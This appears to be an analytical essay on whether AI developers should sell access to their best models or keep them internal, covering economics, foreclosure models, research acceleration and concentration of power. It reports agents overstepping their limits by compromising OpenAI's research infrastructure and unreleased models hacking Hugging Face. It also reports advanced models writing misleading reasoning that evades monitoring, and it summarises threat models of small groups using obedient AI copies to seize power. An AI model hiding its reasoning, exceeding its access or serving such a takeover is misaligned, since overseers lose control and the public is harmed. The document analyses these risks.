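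A developer that has committed to buying chips owes the money whether it sells access or keeps the model for itself, so the commitment alone doesn't make selling the best use of the chips. But some of them have to produce cash. A research breakthrough may be worth more than a year of sales, but it won't bring in money in time to pay suppliers next month. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, which would cover its compute bills for more than three years at the third quarter's rate, but less than a sixth of its commitments. Anthropic could therefore keep a model to itself for a while, but it would still need customers to meet those commitments.

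Developers that need investors have another reason to keep selling access. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 17, offers 801 million new shares at an expected $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 to $63 billion before fees. Kantrowitz warns that withholding the best models would probably wreck a developer's API revenue just as it was trying to sell shares. Gertz and Kilcrease report that investor documents projected profits at Anthropic from 2028 and at OpenAI from 2030, and that both companies expected much of their revenue to come from sales to businesses.

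Shareholders would have little direct power to make Anthropic sell access, however. According to the filing, the founders' shares carry 50.1 percent of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally, and a separate trust generally elects a majority of the board. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also balance stockholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Investors who disliked a decision to keep a model could still sell their shares, and a lower share price would make it more expensive to raise money for chips. But investors may not want sales above all. Mowshowitz reads the filing as making the automation of AI research the core of the business plan, which would mean that investors have also backed extensive internal use of the models.

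Customers also know things the developer doesn't. One commenter on Abramovitch's essay asked why shopping centres rent space to shops instead of running the shops themselves. Another said that managing a pharmaceutical laboratory takes skills that the heads of AI companies don't have, and expected developers to move first into software, where they understand the work. A model may help design a drug, but a company still has to run clinical trials and persuade regulators, which takes far longer than a lead measured in months would last.

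Selling access also lets thousands of companies look for good uses at their own expense. Gertz and Kilcrease note that the success of ChatGPT and Claude Code apparently surprised the companies that made them, while OpenAI's video app Sora drew a lot of early attention but cost more in compute than it could earn. If developers can't predict which of their own products will succeed, they will probably also misjudge which businesses to enter. According to Sacra, more than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000. If Anthropic kept its models in-house, it would lose these customers' experiments and have only the few its own staff could run.

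Using a model also produces knowledge, though the developer doesn't always get it. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical model in which a customer adapts a developer's AI model for an application and learns how to work with it, so adapting models from the same family later costs less. A competing developer arrives in the second period. If the customer's experience doesn't carry over to the competitor's model, switching is expensive, and the first developer keeps the customer.

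In Xu and colleagues' economic model, when the learning effect is strong enough, the developer does best by charging little at first, so that the customer uses the AI model a lot and becomes attached to it. When the effect is weak, the developer charges a high fee and accepts that the customer will leave. A developer that keeps its AI model for internal use gives up this chance to win customers for its later models, and a rival that sells access may take that chance instead.

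The same study tests what happens when the developer and the application maker merge, which is close to building the product in-house. The merged company saves the fee between them and invests more in adapting the model, but it commits itself to its own model even if a competitor's becomes cheaper to adapt. The merger increases their joint profit when learning is strong but can reduce it when learning is weak. An in-house business therefore risks being left with a worse model if the developer falls behind, while independent competitors can switch.

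Abramovitch points out that some feedback goes to companies that sit between developers and users. Cursor, a programming tool that sells access to several developers' models, can record which suggestions its users accept and train its own models on that data. A developer that sells only through an API may miss this data and help a competitor collect it. This gives developers a reason to offer their own products even if they also sell access.

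The decision also depends on what rivals do. If two developers have equally good models and one keeps its model private, customers can buy from the other, so the first loses sales without gaining exclusivity. Each might earn more if both kept their models private, but each would then be tempted to sell to the customers the other had refused. When Anthropic imposed caps, OpenAI offered higher limits, which shows how quickly a competitor can respond. Keeping a model private makes most sense when the developer is clearly ahead, or when it uses the model for something that stays valuable even if others have similar models, such as research on its next model.

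OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has rejected keeping the best AI from the public. "I want to put that in everyone's hands," he said in an interview quoted by Big Technology, calling concentrated power over AI "a terrifying thing". In August 2026 he again warned against control of AI by a handful of companies or people, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). His position suits a company that sells to a very large public, and it does not bind OpenAI if the economics change. It is also compatible with Kantrowitz's proposal, because a company can put a product in everyone's hands without selling the model to other companies.

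### A supplier that competes with its customers

A developer can sell access to competitors but give them worse service than its own products get. In *The Inference Bottleneck*, Besanson (2026) works out when this would be profitable. Giving competitors worse service would be a form of foreclosure, in which a supplier favours its own product by refusing or worsening an input that its competitors need.

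The paper's model has one supplier, which sells AI service to a number of identical rivals and also has an application of its own. The quality of any application is

Q = αq + (1 − α)e,

where q is the quality of the AI service it receives, such as its speed and reliability, and e is the effort its maker puts in. The number α, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the AI service in the result. For a programming tool it might be 0.7 or 0.8, and for creative writing 0.4 or 0.5. The supplier sets the access fee and the quality of service for itself and for each rival. Rivals decide whether to enter the market, and consumers then choose among the applications.

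The supplier does best by giving rivals worse service than its own application gets if

α m_U s_U [(1 − s_U) + s] > pρη/q_i.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| α | Weight of AI service in an application's quality |
| m_U | Supplier's profit margin on its own application |
| s_U | Market share of the supplier's application |
| s | Market share of each rival |
| p | Fee that each active rival pays for access |
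| ρ | Probability that a rival enters the market |
| η | Percentage increase in ρ when a rival's service improves by 1 percent |
| q_i | Quality of service that each rival receives |

The left side is the benefit to the supplier's own application, which gains customers when the supplier improves its own service (the part with 1 − s_U) and when it worsens a rival's (the part with s). The right side is the access revenue the supplier loses when poor service keeps rivals out. The gap in service is the difference between the two sides divided by γ, which measures how steeply the cost of quality rises.

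In a hypothetical example, α is 0.8, the supplier's market share is 0.5 and each rival's is 0.1, with m_U = 2, ρ = 0.8, η = 0.5 and γ = 1. If market shares stay fixed, the supplier gives its own application service of quality 0.40, and the access fee determines what rivals get.

| Access fee p | Rivals' service quality | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| 0.6 | 0.45 | None |

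When the fee is low, the supplier cares more about winning customers for its own application than about keeping rivals in business, but a high fee makes each rival too valuable to drive away. The gap also shrinks when rivals respond strongly to bad service, and grows with the supplier's profit margin and the importance of AI service to the product. Having more rivals could widen or narrow the gap.

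These results help explain why developers with similar models may treat customers differently. Besanson estimates that Anthropic got about 80 percent of its revenue from businesses and API customers in early 2026, so it had little reason to degrade their service to help its consumer app. OpenAI got about 66 percent from ChatGPT and had more to gain from favouring its own product. Anthropic has more reason to favour its own product in programming, where Claude Code competes with tools such as Cursor that run on Anthropic's models. Besanson found no public evidence, as of April 2026, that Anthropic gave Claude Code better service.

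In an extension of the economic model that adds time, rivals first build their products around the supplier's AI, which makes it costly to leave. The supplier treats them well until they depend on it, then lowers its service until staying is no better for them than leaving. A rival that foresees this may never enter the market.

Real cases of foreclosure would be hard to recognise, because a shortage of chips can look the same from outside. In spring 2026, developers complained that Claude Opus 4.6 had got worse, and some suspected that Anthropic had moved computing power to Mythos. Anthropic denied doing so deliberately. Besanson notes that foreclosure, ordinary reallocation of chips, and changes in what people were asking the model to do could all have produced the complaints. A company that follows the rule for dividing scarce chips may serve customers badly without meaning to harm a competitor.

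The model's most important simplification is that it has only one supplier. Besanson puts Anthropic's share of business API use at 32 percent, OpenAI's at 25 percent and Google's at 20 percent, so a badly treated customer can often switch. Software that sends requests to whichever model is best or cheapest makes switching easier still. The model represents all this with η, the strength of rivals' response, and leaves out how suppliers would react to one another. It also assumes a flat fee for access. Real developers usually charge by the token, so they lose revenue when poor service reduces a rival's use, even if the rival stays. That makes bad service less attractive than the model implies.

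The paper also assigns numbers to actual companies, but describes them as a comparison of risks, not as measurements. Many of the inputs are judgments. Its result for Google, a service gap of 0.27, doesn't follow from its formula. With the values it gives (α = 0.80, m_U = 0.40 and γ = 1), the formula limits the quality of Google's own service to 0.08, so the gap between that and a rival's service can't exceed 0.08. The model is useful for showing the direction of each effect, but its figures for companies shouldn't be relied on.

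### Withholding the best model

Besanson also considers a supplier that sells one model to everyone and reserves a better one for itself and selected partners. Besanson describes this arrangement with two numbers. The tier gap τ is the difference in ability between the two models as a fraction of the better model's ability, so scores of 70 and 100 give a gap of 0.3. The exclusivity κ is the fraction of paying customers who can't use the better model. If either is zero, the supplier gains nothing from exclusion, because the models are equally good or every paying customer can use the better one. If both are positive, the supplier's gain from weakening its competitors grows as either increases.

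For Mythos in April 2026, the paper puts τ at 0.25 to 0.40 in cybersecurity and κ at about 0.95. These values are high, but they describe only an incentive. Anthropic's partners included its competitors Google and Microsoft, and a company trying to weaken its competitors would be unlikely to give them the model. The paper also acknowledges that withholding a model can benefit society if the model is dangerous and the restriction prevents enough of the harm.

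The proof includes the customers a supplier gains by denying a rival its better model, but omits the fee the rival would have paid, which is the main cost of keeping the model. With that fee included, greater exclusivity could reduce the supplier's profit, just as poor service does in the basic economic model when the access fee is high. A developer with a small application business and many customers willing to pay for its best model would usually earn more by selling access.

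Besanson argues that the profits from a withheld model last as long as the supplier chooses not to release it, because competition among ordinary models doesn't reduce them. That holds only until a rival offers something comparable, as Zhipu did in cybersecurity within months of the Mythos announcement.

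## Internal use and the gap between unreleased and public models

A developer can benefit from exclusive use of a model even if it later releases it, because it has every model to itself for some time before release. During that time it can test the model and use it to write code, run experiments, and help build the next one. If this speeds up research, the developer's best private model can move further ahead of its best public one, even if it waits no longer than before to release each model.

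### What developers do with a model before release

Companies spend some of the time before a model's release testing it. Delaney and Acharya wrote in August 2025 that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spent months inside their companies while staff tested their safety, measured their abilities and refined them. But staff can use a model while colleagues are still testing it, as Anthropic's staff did with Mythos Preview. Delaney and Acharya expected internal use before release to become more attractive as models became able to do the work of engineers and researchers, since a company that sold such a model would give its competitors the same tool.

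OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) sorts the tasks of the company's coding agents into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing ideas, building code and datasets, running experiments and hardware, analysing results, and communicating them. In January 2026 the agents mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August researchers were using them more in every phase, especially for technical help and monitoring training runs, though high-level planning still made up very little of the agents' output. Several teams held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had gone wrong, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them.

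Internal use has spread beyond research. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that from November 2025 to June 2026, median use rose 56-fold in the research department, 32-fold in customer support and 13-fold in the legal department.

A model can also contribute directly to its successor. Delaney and Acharya mention generating training data, designing the reward models that score another model's answers during training, and making training more efficient. A developer can do all this with a public model too, and OpenAI's September figures don't separate the work of public models from that of private ones. They measure how much a developer uses AI internally, not how much it gains from having a better model than everyone else.

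### How much of the work agents complete

OpenAI updated its figures on November 18 in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). The October column below is based on The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

| Measure | Earlier figure | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on delegated tasks of two to four hours | 23% (March) | 46% |
| Success on delegated tasks of four to eight hours | 13% (March) | 35% |
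| Median researcher's daily use of agents, at list prices | over $600 (mid-August) | $2,400 |
| Agent running time per human workday, in eight-hour days | 3.1 (mid-August) | 5.7 |

The hours in the first two rows are the time a person would need, not the time the agent took. The 46 percent covers tasks that agents finished without anyone stepping in. It includes only tasks that researchers delegated, so it isn't the share of OpenAI's research that AI does. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build its infrastructure.

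The $2,400 is what an outside customer would pay for the same usage at OpenAI's published prices. Over 240 workdays, it comes to $576,000 per researcher. OpenAI's marginal cost is presumably lower, but when chips are short, the company may be giving up close to the full amount in sales. The median quadrupled in about two months, which fits Emberson's finding in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. The heaviest users use up to $23,000 worth a day, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

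Doubling the success rate can more than double the net time saved, because people have to check the failures as well as the successes. Suppose researchers delegate 100 tasks that would each take them three hours, spend half an hour checking each result, and get nothing useful from the failures. At a 23 percent success rate, the agents save 69 hours of work and checking takes 50, for a net gain of 19 hours. At 46 percent, they save 138 hours and checking still takes 50, so the net gain is 88 hours, more than four times as much.

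Better models may not explain all of the rise, because OpenAI's researchers also changed what they delegated. Udinmwen reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but only 25 percent of tasks that involved writing inference code. If a fifth of delegated tasks were checks and the rest were inference code, the overall success rate would be 36 percent. If half were checks, it would be 52 percent with the same model.

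OpenAI also asked 101 people how much of their team's headcount they would trade for three months of access to its best agents. The median answer was 40 percent. The trade was hypothetical, so the answers measure enthusiasm more than output.

Anthropic instead estimates the share of its AI research and development work that Claude leads, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. It put that share at 26 percent in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. The index weights tasks by the human working time they represent, and Claude supplied some of the ratings. OpenAI's 46 percent is a success rate on selected tasks rather than a share of all work, so the two figures don't show which company is ahead.

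### From a better model to the next one

The benefits of internal use can compound. A better model helps researchers write code and run experiments faster, so they finish the next model sooner, and that model helps them more. People in the field call the extreme form of this recursive self-improvement.

Suppose that, without AI help, a developer would need six months of research for each new model. Its current model makes research 1.5 times as fast, so the next one takes four months. That model makes research twice as fast as it would be without AI, so its successor takes three. The developer has two new models after seven months instead of twelve. By then, a competitor that started at the same point but had no AI help would have finished one new model and be a month into the next. If the competitor could buy access to each model on the day the developer finished it, and had as many chips,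 it could work at the same speed. The internal-only period therefore gives the developer an advantage in research even if it eventually releases every model. Mink, in *OpenAI's research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage*, points to large budgets for running the models as another advantage, one that release does not remove.

METR, an outside group, tried to measure the effect at Anthropic by studying internal data for eleven weeks and holding about fifteen interviews (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were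 nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

The evidence METR could publish comes largely from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80 percent. Taken literally, that would mean AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old one.

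Outsiders can't fully check this conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers speed up. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The result is somewhat more credible because METR's staff hadn't expected it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the METR researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

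Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which the company meets when AI plausibly makes progress twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much. In its filing to sell shares, the company warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) writes that she thinks Anthropic already has. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

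### Where the loop can stall

Faster coding is of limited use to a researcher who is waiting for chips. Suppose three of the six months in the earlier example are spent on code and analysis and the other three on waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the code and analysis ten times as fast, the project takes 3.3 months, which is about 1.8 times as fast overall. Even if that work took no time, the project would only go twice as fast. Kwa, a METR researcher, applies similar reasoning to reports of large increases in code output, though some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. A team that writes much more code may be testing more ideas without finding good ones any more often.

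The limit isn't fixed, because AI can also help researchers choose better experiments or run each one on fewer chips. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any other month since the company began counting in January 2025. But OpenAI also had far more chips by then, so the record doesn't show how much AI agents contributed.

Safety problems can interrupt the loop too. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service used in training. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. On August 7, OpenAI confined its Astra model to more secure environments because of early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power for experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent,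 but the amount for other models rose by 17 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the drop. Those percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total. The restriction therefore slowed work on OpenAI's best internal model, but most of the computing power was still used for research.

People also have to direct the agents and check their work. In OpenAI's September data, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. A burst of output can require a lot of checking. On October 6, OpenAI published mathematical results from an internal model, and the next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. In AI research, a team that accepts a faulty improvement may discover the fault only after a large training run.

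Agents still do some tasks poorly. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers, and notes that progress on other work may not have sped up as much. If choosing a research direction is the scarce skill, agents that excel at everything else will speed up research but won't remove that bottleneck.

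That limit may also be moving. OpenAI's researchers complained about the agents' judgment and about "AI slop", and when they sampled ideas from the work behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited those ideas to people. But for GPT-6.2 Astra, they said Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about pretraining. Mowshowitz reads METR's assessment as finding no bottleneck or diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

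### How a fixed delay can hide a growing gap

METR's "time horizon" makes it possible to estimate how much a release delay matters. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025), who introduced the measure at METR, define it as the time people typically take on tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly software work, and has the model attempt the same tasks. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a person two hours, more of the shorter ones and fewer of the longer ones. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model can keep running.

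In August 2025, Delaney and Acharya cited a horizon of around two hours for GPT-5 and a doubling time of roughly seven months. By November 2026, the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, and public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026).

Suppose the horizon of a developer's best internal model doubles every T months. After t months it is

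H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/T),

where H₀ is the horizon at the start. If the developer releases each model d months after it starts using it, the public at any moment has the model from d months ago. The internal horizon divided by the public one is therefore

H(t)/H(t − d) = 2^(d/T).

| Release delay | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 2 times |
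| 4 months | 1.5 times | 2.2 times | 4 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 8 times |

With a four-month delay, the internal model's horizon is 1.5 times the public model's if horizons double every seven months, 2.2 times at METR's latest rate, and 4 times if they double every two months. Someone who tracks only the delay might miss this widening gap. The four-month figure is an illustration, not a measurement of any company's practice.

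The gap in hours between the internal and public horizons grows even if the doubling time stays the same. With a four-month delay and a doubling time of 3.6 months, the internal horizon is about 58 hours when the public one is 27, a difference of 31 hours. A year earlier, the horizons would have been 5.8 and 2.7 hours, a difference of about three. At the later date, the internal model can attempt projects that take more than a working week, which the public model would usually fail.

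Doubling the horizon doesn't double a model's economic value, and horizons on software tasks may be a poor guide to other work. The gap is also smallest on the day a new model is released and widens until the next release. The formula assumes that the developer's private models improve at the same pace as its public ones. If internal use is speeding up research, the newest private models may be further ahead than the public trend implies.

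Open-weight models are at least as far behind the best internal model as they are behind the best public one. In early December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed model, which corresponds to a horizon ratio of 1.8 at METR's rate. If the best internal model were a further four months ahead, the total lag would be seven months and the ratio, by the same arithmetic, about 3.8.

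A developer can also run its model more intensively than most customers can. Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz, estimates that developers have something like 10,000 times the computing power of ordinary users. The comparison is loose, but the advantage would remain even if the company released every model on the day its training finished.

### Have the internal-only periods grown longer?

In 2025, it was reasonable to object to warnings about a widening gap on the grounds that companies were not visibly keeping models internal for longer. OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, but that was before most of the recent concern about internal use. Some more recent cases have dates that allow a comparison.

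| Model | In internal use or training | Available outside | Approximate interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2022 | March 2023 | 6 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | February 24, 2026 | To some customers by March 26 | 1 month or less |
| GPT-6 Astra | By late July 2026 | By October 2026 | 3 months or less |
| Anthropic's "Model 2" | Training finished in July 2026 | Not by early November | More than 3 months |

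The intervals don't all start at the same point. For example, OpenAI was still experimenting with Astra-class models in July, so it had a finished Astra to itself for less than the time shown. Mythos Preview never went on general sale, and the public got a model of the same class only in June, about three and a half months after internal use began.

These cases still show no clear trend towards longer delays, so the objection has held up better than the warnings might suggest. But a list of released models leaves out finished models that are still unreleased, which may have the longest delays. Anthropic's pause on general releases from November 30 will lengthen the wait for any finished model it covers.

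A shorter delay can also go with a larger gap when the doubling time is also shorter. GPT-4's six-month delay corresponds to a ratio of 1.8 at the older doubling time of seven months. The three and a half months between the first internal use of Mythos and the general release of a similar model corresponds to a ratio of about 2 at the newer doubling time of 3.6 months.

The name "Model 2" comes from an appendix to METR's assessment, which lists four unreleased Anthropic models. *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Anthropic finished Model 3 between August and September and Model 4 between September and October. It also reports that Model 4 scored 178.6 on Anthropic's capability index, compared with 174.5 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 172.5 for Claude Mythos 5.1, which were both public by then.

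Model 4 scored 4.1 points higher than Opus 5.5 on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index. On the original index, 8 points corresponded to about four months of progress in early 2026. If Anthropic's version uses a similar scale, Model 4 was around two months ahead. At METR's doubling time, that would mean a time horizon about 1.5 times as long. The real gap could be larger, because benchmarks can't measure much improvement once models get nearly everything right. The gap may also have been short-lived, since Anthropic has now released Claude Fable 5.2, and Model 4 could be that model under a code name.

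Mowshowitz argues that the data from Anthropic's public models alone could be explained as a single jump at Mythos, with no lasting change in the pace of AI progress. Adding the internal models makes that explanation much harder to defend and raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. This is some evidence that the gap between internal and public models is growing, but it comes from only a few models at one company.

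### Results from unreleased models

The strongest evidence that unreleased models have unusual abilities is work that outsiders can examine. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. He released the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so readers don't have to trust Anthropic that it is correct. Mills also reports that an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce proofs for hundreds of mathematical problems. OpenAI's *The work now within reach* describes an internal model's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize.

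These results show what the private models have done, but not how far ahead of the public models they are. Alpöge guided Claude's approach for much of the work, and most customers have neither that expertise nor an AI company's computing budget. Measuring the gap would require giving a public model the same guidance and computing power. If the public model failed, the difference would come from the model, but if it succeeded, the proof would be evidence of what skilled people can do with enough computing power.

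Mathematics is also an unusually favourable case, because proofs are easy to check. An unreleased model might be far ahead of public models in mathematics but only slightly ahead at judging which product to build.

Unreleased models have also caused documented harm. According to Mills, they were responsible for the hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In its September report, OpenAI cites the incident as the reason it paused some of its training. The hack shows that a model can affect people outside the company that built it before any of them can use it, but not how a public model would have performed in the same circumstances.

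### What employees told Axios

Mills's report for Axios, published on November 24, suggests a much larger gap than the published scores show. At least two dozen people told her that Anthropic and OpenAI were struggling to make their "far more powerful" internal models safe enough to release. Some thought the companies could solve the problem, while others wanted them to stop training new models. The models did not yet far surpass people in nearly every field, but recent advances had shocked researchers.

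Mills's sources said the best internal models were difficult or impossible to contain in tests. Developers have often monitored a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers, but the sources said the most advanced models sometimes left out this reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it. That would make a model riskier to release and harder for its developer to trust with the developer's own research.

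The report has enough sources that it probably doesn't rest on one person's impression, and it covers two competing companies. But the sources are anonymous, some of them work outside the companies, and "far more powerful" is not a measurement. The testimony could be true even if some sources had a motive to exaggerate. People who want stricter safety rules have a reason to stress how dangerous the models are, and employees who own shares benefit if investors think the company has something extraordinary it hasn't released.

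The testimony is also hard to reconcile with a lead of 4.1 points on the index in October. The sources may have meant newer models, or abilities that the index measures poorly. They may also have been comparing the models with safeguards removed, or exaggerating. The Riemann proof makes the testimony more believable but doesn't show how large the gap is. I consider it established that stronger unreleased models exist, and plausible but unproven that they are far stronger across most kinds of work.

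The debate about permanently withholding future models rests on the same testimony. Some people involved think a solution is for the companies to keep their most capable models internal and offer outsiders products for business, science and mathematics that use them. Kantrowitz proposed a similar arrangement for commercial reasons, but their motive is safety. Other employees told Mills they feared that executives would put profits first and release the models anyway.

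The companies' replies addressed safety rather than the size of the gap. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson cited the delay in training a recent model and said the company might hold back "even when it costs us". The spokesperson added that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." OpenAI's agents had compromised the company's own research infrastructure that summer, so the warning applies as much to the first day of internal use as to the day of release.

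## Who gets the capability under each form of access

The company that built an unreleased model gets the benefit of its work. The company can open access to partners, customers or the public, and the form of access affects who benefits most and who can take the capability away.

### Internal use only

When a developer keeps a model to itself, its managers and staff get all the extra capability. Everyone else gets only what the developer makes with it, such as a mathematical proof or a cheaper model for sale. Outsiders don't rely on the model from day to day, so they lose little if the developer shuts it down. They also can't use it to compete with the developer or check what the developer is doing.

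Stix and colleagues worry that a company in this position could accumulate economic and political power unnoticed. Outsiders follow AI progress mostly by testing public models and tracking chip purchases, and neither would reveal a private model that improved through better software. In one of their examples, algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year, and a company's internal AI raises that to nine times. The company would then make a normal year's progress in six months without building a new data centre that outsiders could notice.

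They also doubt that the usual checks would restrain such a company. With copies that work day and night, it might outcompete human-staffed firms in almost any industry it entered. Regulators would struggle to keep up with its decisions, and trade unions would have little leverage over an employer that had few human workers and could train its copies not to strike.

Political power could follow in two ways. Without anyone planning it, a government might come to rely so heavily on the company's AI for intelligence analysis or cyber defence that it could hardly refuse the company anything. Or a small group might deliberately use the AI to seize power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined the second possibility in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper for the research group Forethought.

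They argue that anyone seizing power has so far needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to carry out decisions, and any of these people can refuse, delay or warn others. If AI copies can do this work, a leader no longer needs their consent. Someone with exclusive access to the best copies would also have abilities in hacking, strategy and weapons design that opponents couldn't match. Stix and colleagues imagine an executive and a few trusted researchers who have unrestricted use of their company's next model. The group might start with harmless projects and drift into serving its own ends, with few other people involved who could object or leave a paper trail.

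An illegal plan is more likely to be exposed when more people know of it. Suppose each person who knows has a 5 percent chance of exposing it, independently of the others. The chance that nobody exposes it is about 0.6 percent with 100 people, 60 percent with ten, and 86 percent with three. AI copies can therefore be dangerous without replacing everyone, because cutting the group from 100 people to ten is enough to make the plan more likely than not to stay secret.

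### What a small group would still need

The copies first have to be good enough to replace the staff, and in late 2026 they weren't. OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers gave them. An ordinary company can have people correct the failures, but conspirators can't safely bring in more people. Better models will also weaken this limit more directly than any other.

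The copies also have to obey. Developers train the models they sell to refuse harmful requests, but Stix and colleagues point out that in research, AI companies also use "helpful-only" versions that comply with every request. An insider with one of these would not need to get around refusals. But an obedient model may still be unreliable over months of unsupervised work. When agents compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI found that the people who run the copies don't always control them. A group that used such agents to take power might lose that power to the agents.

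Every copy also needs chips. A leader who took most of a company's chips would have to turn customers away, and the customers would notice. A small group might need far fewer. Copies doing the work of 100,000 people would use 1.4 percent of OpenAI's capacity in October 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimate, and that could go unnoticed amid ordinary changes in demand. At the bottom of Epoch AI's range, they would use a quarter, which would be hard to hide. The need for chips therefore makes it much harder to dominate whole industries, but does little to prevent someone from running a few thousand copies as skilled hackers. A cloud company that rents chips to the developer could cut the developer off, but only if the cloud company knew what the copies were doing.

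The need for partners outside the company is probably a more durable limit, because copies in a data centre can't occupy a parliament or build a missile. Stix and colleagues, drawing on Davidson and his co-authors, describe several ways around this. The group might hack automated military systems, develop new weapons in secret, or paralyse opponents before they could organise a response. It might also exploit AI that the armed forces already use, if that AI follows illegal orders or has a hidden loyalty to the people who built it.

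Making weapons takes factories and suppliers, though, and so still requires many of the people the copies were supposed to replace. A hidden loyalty is useful only if the armed forces have adopted the AI, so that route depends on supplying the model to others as well as using it internally. Governments don't always want the model. In June 2026 Anthropic was on a Pentagon blacklist, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which would have made this route harder for anyone at the company.

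The group's lead also has to last long enough. In December 2026 the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best public ones, and more than one company was at the frontier. If turning AI work into weapons, money or political support takes a year, opponents will have comparable AI long before the group is ready. The lead would last longer if internal use sped up research enough to keep widening the gap. But a cyberattack might take days, so a short lead could be enough if that were all the group needed.

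Leaks about Mythos and later unreleased models suggest that the plan would have been hard to keep secret in 2026. But such leaks come from staff, and a company that had replaced most of its staff with copies would have fewer people to make mistakes or talk to reporters. Leaks would therefore offer less protection just as the copies became able to carry out the plan.

### Selected partners and Project Glasswing

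A developer can give selected organisations access to a model, which reduces the developer's exclusive advantage without opening the model to everyone. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

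Anthropic's stated reason was security. It expected other models to match Mythos's hacking skill before long, and careless or malicious people might use them, so it wanted defenders to fix important software first. Mythos had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. It had also found a flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

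Anthropic promised its partners up to $100 million in usage credits, or about $2 million each if around 50 organisations shared them equally. Once the credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

How much the partners gained depends on the difference between finding a flaw (a vulnerability) and building a way to use it in an attack (an exploit). Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined the results of about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploits. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent interval of three to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Some sceptics had thought the two models were about equal, partly because early comparisons used a weaker version of Mythos than partners received.

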